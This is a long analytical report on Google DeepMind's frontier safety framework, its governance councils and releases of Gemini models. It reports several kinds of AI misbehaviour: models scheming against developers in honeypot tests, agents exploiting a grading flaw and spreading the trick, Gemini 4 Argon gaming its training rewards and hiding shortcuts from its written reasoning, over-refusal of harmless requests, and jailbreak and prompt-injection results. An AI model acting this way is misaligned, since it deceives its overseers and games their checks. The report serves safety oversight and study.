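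The reviewers defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The CrowdStrike losses meet that definition but Knight Capital's do not, which makes Knight Capital a weaker example. Both cases were accidents, and a saboteur would have intentions to hide, but it could make a similar change and pass it off as a mistake. The CrowdStrike case shows that a model may need much less stealth than Phuong and colleagues assumed if it works somewhere that a single bad change can do enormous damage.

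Barrett and colleagues found the second premise somewhat better supported. They judged the tests moderately good evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably do the tested tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in real use. The stealth challenges overlapped, so failing several of them was weaker evidence than failing the same number of independent tests. The company also had not proved that the model was using its full abilities.

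The counter-cases added three objections. The first was that behavioral tests can't by themselves establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability, at least not with the confidence a high-stakes decision requires. The second was that a model is not much like a human employee, because it can produce more work than people can realistically review, and many copies can make the same error at once. The third was that testing the product is not enough. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power also require evidence that the organization works safely.

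Some of these demands would be excessive for a research paper. The reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case for one. They also praised the company for publishing an unusually explicit argument and making the tests public. Their main recommendations to developers were practical:

- State which decision the safety case supports and what counts as severe harm.
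- Describe the whole system, including its tools and memory, where staff will use it, and who will oversee it.
- Explain how long the argument will remain valid and what behavior would end it.
- Give trusted reviewers controlled access to evidence that is too sensitive to publish.

For reviewers, they recommended analyzing the risks independently before reading the developer's own analysis, so that they don't inherit its blind spots.

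The recommendation about how long an argument stays valid soon proved important, because the second premise lost most of its support within six months of the review's publication in April 2026. Barrett and colleagues had pointed out that developers are trying to give their models many of the abilities whose absence the argument depends on. For example, an assistant is more useful if it understands its working environment.

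### What happens when a model passes

Gemini 4 Argon passed 14 of the 15 challenges, according to Dragan and Popa, so Google could not rule out that it had reached the stealth and situational awareness TCL. Eleven months earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had passed four.

Some of that increase may not reflect greater ability. The challenges are public, so versions of them could have been in Argon's training data, and testers may have become better at getting a model's best performance. Either would make the model look more capable than it is, which is safer than making it look less capable. The score also doesn't prove that Argon is as stealthy as the most skilled humans. But low scores were the main evidence that Gemini lacked these abilities, and Google no longer has that evidence for its newest generation.

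Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind can accept the risk from a model at this TCL if it shows that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, or if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities needed to cause significant harm. Evidence about the model's inclinations therefore has to provide much of the assurance that the inability argument used to provide. The company's Argon report includes a broad assessment of loss-of-control risks, with its scope and key assumptions set out, and a separate assessment of the model's alignment.

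Showing that a model won't misbehave is harder than showing that it can't. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests, testers can be about 95 percent confident that it would misbehave in fewer than 0.3 percent of similar situations. But if Google's engineers used it for a million coding sessions a month, it could still misbehave in up to about 3,000 of them.

This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real work. Good situational awareness, which ended the inability argument, also makes good behavior in tests less reassuring, because a model that has it is more likely to know when it is being tested.

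### Honeypots and other tests of inclination

Tests are harder to recognize when they are built from real work. Google DeepMind's *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes two methods for testing whether Gemini, working as a coding agent, would undermine the safeguards meant to oversee it if given the opportunity. The first, Gram, places the model in a wide range of simulated workplaces. The second uses honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, based on the code that the company's alignment researchers use.

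Simulations are easier to produce and safer to run, but a model working with real code has fewer clues that it is being tested. Both kinds of test can produce ambiguous results. The post gives an example of "overeagerness" in Gemini, and an overeager model may exceed its authority just to finish the job. If a model switches off a safeguard, the damage could be the same whether it was careless or had a hidden aim, but an engineer would want to know which because the remedies differ.

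Google DeepMind's *AutoHoney* describes an automated way to create honeypots, which the researchers placed in four codebases in real use. They tested several frontier models after giving them goals that conflicted with their developers' wishes. The presence of a goal, the intensity of the threat to it and the scope of the task strongly predicted how often the models schemed, while urgency made little difference. Even a trivial goal, such as promoting mechanical pencils, led to substantial scheming.

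The researchers planted the goals, so these results don't measure how often Gemini schemes in ordinary use, but they show that even a benign conflicting goal can cause trouble. This is worrying because an agent might pick up such a goal from a badly written instruction. The models usually schemed less when they recognized that they were in a test, but in some cases they schemed anyway.

Testing one agent at a time can also miss behavior that spreads between agents. In September 2026, Constantin reported in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that Google DeepMind had given 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on and told them not to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the grading system, and the trick for exploiting it spread through the group in 27 minutes. Fourteen percent of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating. The reporting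 is encouraging, but a company could hardly rely on it as a safeguard without knowing how often agents would report more serious misconduct.

### Shortcuts in Argon's training

Dragan and Popa reported that Argon also tried to game its grading during training, though rarely. Developers train a model partly by scoring its work and reinforcing whatever scores well, so a model that gets a high score without doing the task properly can learn to repeat the shortcut. Such behavior doesn't require a hidden plan, and most of it would be harmless outside training. But even a rare habit can matter in a model that does a lot of work. If Argon took an improper shortcut in one of every 10,000 tasks, it would take 500 in five million.

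Developers can catch some shortcuts by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind rated 99.98 percent of the transcripts it checked as comprehensible and 99.85 percent as informative about the model's output. It also said that, apart from penalties for length and some minor exceptions, its training rewards did not depend on what the model wrote in its reasoning. This matters because a model that is penalized for writing that it is about to cheat may learn to cheat without writing it down.

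During Argon's training, Google accidentally applied a penalty to the model's written reasoning. The rate at which the model took shortcuts without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent, according to Dragan and Popa. Argon may have taken just as many shortcuts as before and mentioned fewer of them. That is still a serious problem for anyone monitoring the model, because readable reasoning can omit what a monitor needs to know.

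Google was right to disclose the mistake, which other developers could easily make. The mistake matters especially for a model that may have reached the stealth TCL, because monitoring written reasoning is Google DeepMind's example of a safeguard for high-risk internal uses of such models. To catch shortcuts that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning, staff also have to check what it did, which takes more work when an agent has changed thousands of lines of code.

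## How findings reach the review councils and what the councils decide

Google DeepMind's testers assess how close a model has come to each threshold. More senior reviewers then decide whether Google can accept the risk of releasing it. Google has named several councils that do this kind of review, but its current framework doesn't identify the one that can stop a launch.

### From a test result to a release

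Take a model that does alarmingly well on the chemistry tests. Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, the finding moves upward like this:

1. The model crosses the alert threshold for CBRN. Staff analyze how close it is to the CCL, with help from outside experts if they need it.
2. Staff draw up a response plan.
3. If the model has reached the TCL or the CCL, staff test the safeguards and write a residual risk assessment. At the CCL they add a safety case.
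4. "The appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. If it is, Google may release the model. Staff watch for misuse afterward, and any material change to the safety case goes back to the reviewers.

Step 4 applies only to models that have reached a TCL or CCL. If staff conclude that a model has crossed the alert threshold but reached neither level, its risk counts as acceptable under the framework without further review. The decisive judgment may therefore come before step 4, and the framework doesn't specify who makes it. This was the case for Gemini 3 Pro in 2025, when Google placed it above the cyber alert threshold but below the CCL. Senior reviewers may well have discussed that finding, but the framework did not require them to approve a safety case.

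Version 2.0 brought senior reviewers in sooner. Corporate governance bodies were to review and approve the response plan once a model reached an alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold while that rule was in force, so at least one such body should have approved the plan. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 omit the rule.

The newer versions are stricter about when a safety case must be approved. Version 2.0 required approval only before "general availability," so Google could have released a preview of a dangerous model first. Versions since 3.0 require approval before any external release.

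### The councils

Only version 2.0 names any councils.

| Version | Councils named | What reviewers had to approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | None | Nothing specified |
| 2.0 | AGI Safety Council, Responsibility and Safety Council, Trust & Compliance Council | Response plans at alert thresholds, and safety cases before general release |
| 3.0 | None | Safety cases before external release and, for AI research, large-scale internal use |
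| 3.1 | None | Residual risk assessments, with safety cases at a CCL, before external release and, for AI research and misalignment, high-risk internal use |

Even in version 2.0, the company listed the three councils only as examples and joined them with "and/or," so approval from one of them might have been enough.

The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews the laboratory's research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, and advises the teams involved. In March 2026 Google DeepMind listed the council's co-chairs as Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King. The AGI Safety Council, under Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from future systems. In 2025 Google DeepMind described its job as analyzing those risks and recommending safety measures. Version 2.0 also made it responsible for periodically reviewing how the company implemented the framework.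 The company named no other members of either council. The Trust & Compliance Council belongs to Google as a whole, and version 2.0 names it without giving its remit, chair or members.

A fourth body, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, may matter more than any of these. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says that model launches go to this forum, which "approves model releases." That makes it the best candidate for "the appropriate governance function." But Google has not said they are the same, and the report came out two months before version 3.1. The report also doesn't list the forum's members.

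The same report describes an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The council advises management and the board on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. Google describes no role for it in individual releases.

Some of the people on these bodies were also close to the work under review. Legg was the executive sponsor of the team that built and ran many of the tests, so his council's reviews of the framework covered work he sponsored. He had less obvious reason than a product manager to hurry a launch, but he might have been inclined to think the team's tests were good enough. King signed the announcements of versions 1.0 and 3.0 while helping to run a council that version 2.0 named as a possible reviewer.

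Version 3.1 added a three-sentence section on governance. In it, Google claims to have a "well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure" with clearly defined responsibilities. The section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and "escalation procedures," but doesn't explain how any of them work.

### The rules for accepting risk

The conditions in version 3.1 depend on which threshold the model has reached.

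| What the model has reached | Condition on safeguards | Condition on security for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| No TCL or CCL | None | None |
| A misuse TCL or CCL | Acceptable residual risk before external release | The recommended level, or whatever else the company judges adequate |
| An AI research CCL | Acceptable residual risk before external release or high-risk internal use | The same |
| The stealth TCL | As for AI research, unless the model is very unlikely to have the propensities needed for significant harm | Whatever the company judges adequate |

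The company can also accept weaker security if it decides that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

The conditions on safeguards don't apply to further development. If a model reached the CBRN CCL halfway through training, Google could keep making it more capable without adding deployment safeguards, as long as it considered the weights secure. The reasoning is that outsiders can't misuse a model they can't access. This depends heavily on the security condition, which is also the easier of the two to satisfy by comparison with other models.

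For a release, reviewers have to decide whether the safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of harm to "an acceptable level," which the framework never defines. For example, if releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of a mass poisoning from 10 in a million to 12 in a million, one reviewer might accept the increase because it is tiny and the model would help millions of people. Another might refuse because they think no product is worth it, and the framework would permit either decision. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective and describes the aim as "balancing safety with innovation."

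Version 3.1 made the rules slightly firmer by dropping the words "for example." In version 3.0, Google DeepMind had written that it would accept the risk of a model at a CCL "if, for example," it met the listed conditions, which left room to accept the risk for other reasons.

### When a competitor's model is less safe

Under version 3.1, reviewers judging safeguards against misuse can consider whether another company's public model has reached the same threshold with less effective safeguards. When judging security, they can consider whether Google's model is at least as well protected as other models with similar capabilities.

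The considerations for AI research do not include the first kind. That makes sense, because a competitor's model behaving badly does not make it safer for Google to deploy a similar model on its own servers.

A made-up case shows how the misuse comparison could change a decision. Gemini has reached the CBRN CCL, and every year 100 groups look for help with a chemical attack. Tests suggest that five of them would get past Gemini's safeguards, and the reviewers think that is too many. Then they learn that a competitor's public model has reached the same CCL and that 30 of the 100 groups can get past its safeguards. If Gemini's five are among those 30, they already have the help they need, and releasing Gemini would add almost no risk. The reviewers could now approve a release they would otherwise have refused, even though Gemini's safeguards have not changed.

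If getting past safeguards is instead mostly luck, the 70 groups that failed with the competitor's model would get another chance with Gemini, and 5 percent of them, or 3.5 groups a year on average, would succeed. Releasing Gemini would help 3.5 new groups rather than five, so the competitor's poor safeguards would have removed only 30 percent of the added risk. Real attackers probably fall between the two cases, since skill helps with any model but a particular jailbreak may work on only one. Groups that get past both sets of safeguards could also use each model to check the other for mistakes.

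There is a good argument for allowing the comparison. If the same five groups can already get everything they need elsewhere, refusing to release Gemini would deprive honest chemists of a useful tool without preventing an attack. Reviewers who ignored the competitor's model would overestimate the harm from the release. The framework also makes the comparison only one of several considerations, so reviewers can give it little weight.

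But Google would need to know what the competitor's model can do for someone who gets past its safeguards, and Google's staff may have access only to the public version. Google would also have a commercial reason to conclude that the other model is just as dangerous. The comparison could also suddenly go out of date if the competitor fixed its safeguards or withdrew the model, as Anthropic briefly had to do in June 2026. Google says it may update its assessments after a release, but it doesn't commit to doing so when the model it used for comparison changes.

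I would trust the comparison more if Google named the other model, published its estimate of how many attackers could already use it, and set a date for checking again.

The security comparison is harder to defend because Google treats matching other models' security as sufficient by itself. For a model that can fully automate a research team's work, the framework recommends Level 4, which should stop routine operations by the most capable state hackers. If Google had reached only Level 3 and a competitor protected a similar model at Level 2, Google could still call its own security adequate, even if a state could break into both companies and steal both models. The wording doesn't require the other model to be well protected, or rule out a comparison with another Google model.

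### What Google keeps private

Google does not publish the councils' votes or any dissenting opinions. Outsiders don't know whether one member can veto a release, whether a tester can appeal, or whether Kavukcuoglu or Pichai can overrule a refusal. Google hasn't identified any model that a council delayed or refused. It kept Gemini 4 Argon from the general public at first, but outsiders can't tell from the limited release who insisted on the limits.

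A council may influence safeguards even if it approves every request. If staff know that it will reject weak safeguards, they may strengthen them before asking for approval. Google could show that this happens by publishing what changed between a team's first submission and the final decision.

The GovAI staff member's review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section "thin" because it doesn't say who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The reviewer also wanted firmer promises about outside involvement, noting that Anthropic has promised to seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. Even so, the reviewer considered version 3.1 an improvement overall and liked its clearer risk management process. The review includes no reply from Google.

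Google's own statements are more general. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in February that it had built the framework into its governance processes for models such as Gemini 2.0. When it introduced version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) said its assessments included "explicit determinations of risk acceptability." Neither statement explains who makes the determination. Some secrecy is reasonable, since reviewers may speak more frankly in private and a detailed safety case could help an attacker. But Google could publish the reviewers' names and voting rules without revealing their discussions or the details of a safety case.

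### The yearly review and notice to governments

Google promises to review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think that the framework has become inadequate or that staff aren't following it. The next review is due by April 2027. Google will assess whether the framework is still suitable for managing the risks and whether the company has kept to it. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" then examine the results. The findings on compliance could answer many of the critics' questions, but Google doesn't promise to publish them. Google promised a yearly update in version 3.0 but promises only a review in version 3.1, which might leave the text unchanged.

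Under the framework, Google aims to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities if it concludes that a model has reached a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety." The information may include the model's characteristics, test results and plans for safeguards, where confidentiality and security allow.

A model can reach a CCL without triggering a warning. If Google believes that its safeguards work, this clause does not require it to tell anyone, even if a government's experts would disagree. A model with an unmitigated risk of this kind should also fail Google's own release conditions, so the clause would matter mainly for unreleased models that someone might steal, or for safeguards that fail after a launch.

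In version 1.0, Google DeepMind was exploring a warning to "relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model reached the evaluation thresholds. Later versions contain a firmer promise, but it applies at a later stage.

Governments can also learn about a model by testing it themselves or from incident reports. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says that the Trump administration's AI task force told developers in October 2026 to report incidents. A warning based on test results could come earlier than an incident report, which comes after something has gone wrong.

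### Outside auditors and the White House deadlines

Google has now agreed to let outsiders check its controls. On September 29, 2026, Pichai and the leaders of five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalizing industry self-regulation.

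Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed to dates in December.

| Deadline | What Google agreed to do | Closest arrangement it has made public |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The Frontier Safety teams |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Outside groups that test individual models |
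| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The framework, which has no such timeline |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The framework's security levels and review process |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of directors meet and check that the company is keeping its promises | The AGI Futures Council, which includes managers and only advises |

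Google could probably meet the first deadline by giving existing staff a new title. But the accord calls for a team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company has fixed any problems. If the people who design Gemini's tests took on that job, they would be checking their own work.

The auditor could make more difference. According to Google's progress report, Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode were among the independent evaluators of Gemini 3, and Britain's AISI had early access. Those groups were assessing a model, whereas an auditor with access to the councils' papers could find out whether reviewers saw a safety case before a launch, whether anyone objected, and what happened next. However, the accord also allows an "evaluator," so Google might hire another firm that tests its controls but doesn't look at how the councils reach their decisions.

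Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* had already proposed a similar arrangement, in which established auditing firms would conduct annual procedural audits of frontier developers and report to a new oversight body. Such an audit can confirm that the right people approved a safety case at the right time, but it would take experts in weapons, cybersecurity or AI to judge whether they were right to approve it.

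Under the accord, the auditors' reports go to the board committee, so the public may never see them. The White House has not set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

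## Releases where a critical threshold could not be ruled out

Google has released at least two Gemini models without being able to rule out that they had reached a CCL: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025 and Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026. It released both with safeguards and a safety case, as if they had reached the threshold.

### Acting without proof

Google DeepMind labels such a model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (critical capability level). The company acts without proof because leaving a dangerous model unprotected is much worse than restricting a harmless one. Suppose staff think there is a 20 percent chance that a model has reached the CBRN threshold, and that if it has, releasing it unprotected would cause 50 expected deaths a year. Releasing it unprotected while they investigate would then cause 10 expected deaths a year. Safeguards that prevent 90 percent of that harm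 would prevent nine of those deaths. If the model turns out to be harmless, the main downside of the safeguards is that some chemists had legitimate questions refused.

Version 3.1 of the framework has one rule for accepting the risk of models that have reached a critical capability level (CCL) and another for models that have not. It has no separate rule for models labeled "cannot rule out." The stricter reading is to treat them as if they had reached the CCL. But Google DeepMind promises to notify governments only if it concludes that a model has reached a CCL, so a model could keep the "cannot rule out" label indefinitely without triggering that commitment.

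### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several ideas in parallel before it answers. After testers placed it at the CBRN alert threshold, Google DeepMind wrote in the model card that it needed more detailed study to decide whether the model had also reached the CCL. It launched Deep Think before finishing that study, when outside testers had delivered only interim results.

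The company wrote an internal safety case based on its safeguards and red-teaming of them, and the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed it before launch. According to the card, this council also "made release decisions." Outsiders therefore know which body reviewed this safety case, which they could not learn from the current framework.

The safeguards focused on the steps of an attack that are difficult and essential. Some stopped the model from giving material help with those steps, and usage limits slowed attempts to extract information piece by piece. An automated system reviewed conversations afterward and flagged suspicious ones for human reviewers, including CBRN experts. The company could then close the worst offenders' accounts.

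Because this review happened after the conversation, it could be slower and more thorough, but it could not stop an answer the user had already received. Google DeepMind argued that building a weapon takes a long time and many exchanges with the model, so reviewers would have many chances to notice an attacker. Suppose the system has a 5 percent chance of catching an attacker in any one conversation. Over 60 conversations, the chance of catching them is about 95 percent. If they need help with only one difficult step and get it in five conversations, the chance is about 23 percent. Using several accounts could reduce that chance further.

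Red teams also tried to defeat the safeguards with universal and query-specific jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak works on many different questions, so it could help an attacker through a whole plot. A query-specific one works only on the question it was written for. The card says which safeguards the company used but does not give the red teams' success rate, so readers cannot tell how well the safeguards worked.

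Deep Think was also more likely to refuse harmless requests. It scored 9.9 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test of following instructions while remaining safe. The company did not link this to the CBRN safeguards in particular, but precautions can inconvenience ordinary users in this way.

### Why the verdict changed

In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that "subsequent analysis" had confirmed Deep Think was below the CCL. In the same report, it placed the newer Gemini 3 Pro below even the alert threshold. Between the two models' releases, it had replaced the framework's version 2.0 definition of the CBRN threshold with the version 3.0 definition.

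| Model | Result under version 2.0 | Result under version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert threshold reached; CCL at first not ruled out | None reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None reported | Alert threshold not reached |

A result in either of the table's empty cells would help separate the effect of the model from the effect of the definition. The later all-clear for Deep Think is hard to place in the table because the company did not say which definition it used.

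A change in Deep Think's abilities cannot explain why the company later ruled out the threshold, since it was reassessing the same model. The company credits further analysis, which is plausible because it said at launch that more study was needed. If that analysis used the old definition of the threshold, new evidence must have settled the question, but if it used the new one, the change of definition could explain some or all of the change in the company's conclusion. The report mentions the updated framework only in its discussion of Gemini 3 Pro, which is weak evidence that the analysis used the old definition.

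For Gemini 3 Pro, the new definition probably mattered more than any difference between the models. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on questions about cloning DNA and about the same on virology, so there is little sign that it had less biological knowledge. But the red-teaming had changed too. The experts who tested Deep Think might have rated it lower if they had used the same summary of what was available on the web as the experts who tested Gemini 3 Pro. The published evidence does not show how much each change contributed, but it gives little reason to think Gemini had become less dangerous.

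The new result put Gemini 3 Pro below the alert threshold, so the framework no longer required a CBRN response plan or safety case. Google DeepMind said it was keeping CBRN safeguards on the model as a precaution. That was sensible, though a voluntary precaution is easier to withdraw than a required one.

### Gemini 4 Argon and the Fairwind Program

Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the CCLs for biology and cyberattack, and it wrote safety cases for both. Version 3.0 of the framework probably made the CBRN threshold harder to reach, and version 3.1 kept that definition, so the biological finding is probably more worrying than the one for Deep Think. Argon also completed every simulated attack in Google's main set, so the company could no longer cite failures on those tests as evidence that the model was below the cyberattack CCL.

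On September 30, 2026, Google began giving Argon to trusted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that these defenders and Google's own teams would get a version without cyber guardrails. Refusals can get in the way of defensive work, because a defender may need to show that an attack works to prove that a flaw is real. In Fairwind, Google therefore relies more on choosing trustworthy users than on making the model refuse.

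Google could not simply reuse a safety case for the public version of Argon for the Fairwind version. If the case relied on Argon refusing to write attack code, it would fail for a version without those refusals. Reviewers would need evidence about how Google vets Fairwind members, protects their accounts and detects misuse.

Google said it needed to release capabilities at this level in phases to do so safely, and that it was still adjusting the guardrails based on early testers' feedback. On October 13, Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Colantuoni (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Argon: protezioni contro usi illeciti del modello* that consumers needed a Google AI Pro or Ultra subscription, and that Google widened access to Fairwind at the same time.

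The 13 days between the two releases gave defenders a short head start. If a hospital takes 60 days to test and install a fix, a flaw that Argon found on the first day would still be unpatched when the public got the model. Zorz notes that Google did not say whether anyone had patched the critical flaw Argon found in hospital software. The guardrails on the public version matter more than the delay because they must keep attackers from using the same capability on flaws that defenders have not yet fixed.

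### How well Argon's safeguards worked

Google trained Argon to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for attack code or help with biological weapons. Colantuoni describes three further layers that work against jailbreaks during the conversation:

1. Google's systems check the request and the conversation around it.
2. Components inside the model look for dangerous requests disguised as harmless ones.
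3. A monitor follows the model's reasoning and can end the conversation if it becomes dangerous.

The third layer could stop an answer before it reached the user, which Deep Think's after-the-fact review could not do. But it depends on the model's reasoning showing what the model is about to do. That may be less of a problem for misuse than for a model hiding its own aims, because anyone asking for a nerve agent recipe needs it to appear in the answer, where a filter can look for it.

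Google also tested whether outsiders could hijack the model by hiding instructions in a web page, email or code. Argon followed such instructions in 0.7 percent of cases, according to Colantuoni. That rate is low for a single attempt, but an attacker can plant the same instruction on thousands of pages. Google separately trained the model to stay within its access limits, report failures honestly and pause for human confirmation.

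In its Argon report, Google DeepMind evaluated the misuse safeguards for coverage, which is how much of the dangerous material they catch, and robustness, which is how well they work when someone is trying to get around them. For example, a filter that blocks every plainly worded question about anthrax but misses the same questions in a fictional story would have good coverage and poor robustness.

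The coverage tests included cyberattack and all of CBRN. In Google's internal evaluations, Argon blocked more CBRN prompts than earlier models, according to Colantuoni. That is encouraging, but a model can also block more prompts by refusing more harmless ones, so the figure is most useful alongside a count of wrongly refused questions.

The report gives separate robustness results for cyberattack and for chemical and biological harm, and it considers how severe a jailbreak is as well as whether it works. Google reported that external testers' biological jailbreaks unlocked fewer than 1 percent of the sub-tasks they tried. This is the most useful public figure on Argon's biological safeguards because it comes from people who were trying to defeat them.

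A 1 percent chance of unlocking a sub-task differs from a 1 percent chance that an attack would succeed. An attacker who already knows most of a procedure may need help with only a few sub-tasks. If help with any one of five would be useful, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being unlocked, the chance of getting useful help is about 5 percent. An attacker who needs help with all five would have almost no chance of getting it.

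Successes may not be independent, because one good universal jailbreak could work on many sub-tasks. The figure covers only the jailbreaks testers found in the time they had, and users may find better ones after release. A low rate is therefore good evidence about Argon's safeguards at launch, but weaker evidence six months later.

### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28, 2026, 15 days after Argon's broad release. Kavukcuoglu presented Carbon as the company's strongest model. Under the framework, Carbon would normally need its own full assessment if it came from a new training run, but might not if it was a later version of Argon.

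Either way, Google would have trouble ruling out that Carbon has reached the cyber CCL. Argon may have reached it, and Carbon is a stronger model that Google advertises for its cybersecurity skills. The inference is weaker for biology, because a model can improve at coding without learning more about viruses.

Argon's safety cases would only partly cover Carbon. If both models run behind the same filters, tests of those filters remain relevant, but Carbon may respond differently to its refusal training and could give more useful answers to anyone who jailbreaks it. If jailbreaks unlocked 1 percent of sub-tasks on both models, but Carbon's answers were twice as likely to solve the attacker's problem, Carbon would pose twice the risk. To show that it had treated Carbon as cautiously as Argon, Google would need to publish a threshold finding for Carbon and say who can use the model without cyber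 guardrails.

### Did the framework constrain these releases?

The documents show that the framework had a modest effect on the Deep Think release. Google DeepMind wrote that it had added the safeguards in response to its CBRN assessment, and it cited the framework as the reason for the safety case and the council's review. It launched the model without knowing whether it had reached the CCL, and the framework did not require it to wait.

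The framework's effect on Argon is harder to judge. Version 3.1 requires safety cases for models at a CCL, and Google wrote them. But Google had kept CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro when no CBRN threshold required them, so it might have protected Argon in much the same way without the framework.

The framework also doesn't require a limited first release. Google said it released the model in phases for safety, and keeping a release small can reduce its risk. Google may also have wanted testers' feedback, or time for the American government's voluntary review. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that the broad release came "after months of delays," as Google tried to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Those delays could have had many causes, so they are not evidence that the framework held the model back. The 13-day restriction is a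 little more impressive because Google had a commercial reason to skip it.

Google could make a stronger case by publishing an example of a safeguard that reviewers rejected, or of a launch that it delayed because a safety case was not ready. The clearest lasting restriction on Argon is on its cyber abilities. Paying customers could use the model after October 13, but the version without cyber guardrails was still limited to vetted defenders and Google's own teams.

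## When safety reports appeared, compared with when models did

Outsiders learn about Google DeepMind's test results mainly from documents the company publishes. These documents are most useful on the day a model comes out, when businesses start to build on it and independent researchers can start to check the company's judgment. In March 2025, Google released what was then its most capable model without any such document and published the first one three weeks later.

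### Four kinds of document

| Document | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | How Google built and tested one model, what the model is for, and its known limits | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 (8 pages) |
| Technical report | The abilities, limits and benchmark scores of a family of models | Gemini 2.5, June 2025 |
| FSF report | One model's results against the framework's thresholds, with the methods behind them | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
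| Safety and Security Report | Threshold results, safeguards, monitoring after launch, trusted access and alignment | Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 (more than 90 pages) |

Model cards are by far the most common type of report. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists more than 50, including cards for robotics and music models.

Most of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) covers ordinary matters such as training data, hardware, intended uses and offensive content. The last page has a table of results for each of the framework's risk domains. The cyber row gives the number of hacking challenges the model solved, followed by "Alert threshold met" and "CCL not reached." The reasoning behind these conclusions appears only in the FSF report.

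The card's results on everyday safety are harder to interpret, because Google DeepMind gives only the change since Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the main text test the change was −10.4 percentage points, an improvement. The rate of bad replies could have fallen from 12 percent to about 2, or from 50 percent to about 40. The company also warns that the figures aren't directly comparable with those on earlier cards, because it has improved its tests. Readers therefore can't work out the actual rate by adding up the changes from one card to the next.

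Some cards also depend on older ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) states that the model builds on Gemini 3 Flash. The company's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* refers readers to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card for details of data processing, hardware and software. This avoids repetition when little has changed, but readers who want all the details may need several cards.

The Deep Think model card referred readers to the Gemini 2.5 technical report for more detail, but that report was already six weeks old and covered the generally available models in the series. At launch, the card was therefore the main public source on Deep Think's CBRN result, the most worrying one Google had reported up to then.

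The Safety and Security Report, new with Gemini 4, combines much of this material. Google DeepMind added sections on how it trains the model to be safe, how it enforces its rules after launch, and "AI control," which means limiting the damage a misaligned model could do. About two pages cover trusted access, including the Fairwind Program for cyber defenders.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

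Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, as "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental." It said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published no model card. *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*, a news summary from the time, lists the model's architecture, size, training methods and training data as undisclosed.

On April 2, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming." A week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that it had not appeared. The spokesperson had said the testing included "assurance evaluations," the category that covers Google's dangerous capability tests. If so, Google probably had at least some of those results on release day but had not published them.

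The six-page model card came out 22 days after the release, on April 16. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and saw it as part of a "race to the bottom" on safety and transparency. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Bankston particularly noted the absence of key results, such as whether testers had managed to trick the model into giving instructions for a biological weapon.

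Bankston suggested that Google either had not finished its safety tests before the release, or had finished them but adopted a policy of withholding the results until all its users had the model. The first explanation would be more alarming, but it is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement. The second fits the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in which Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. Google also promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences," with one "coming soon," but did not say how often they would appear.

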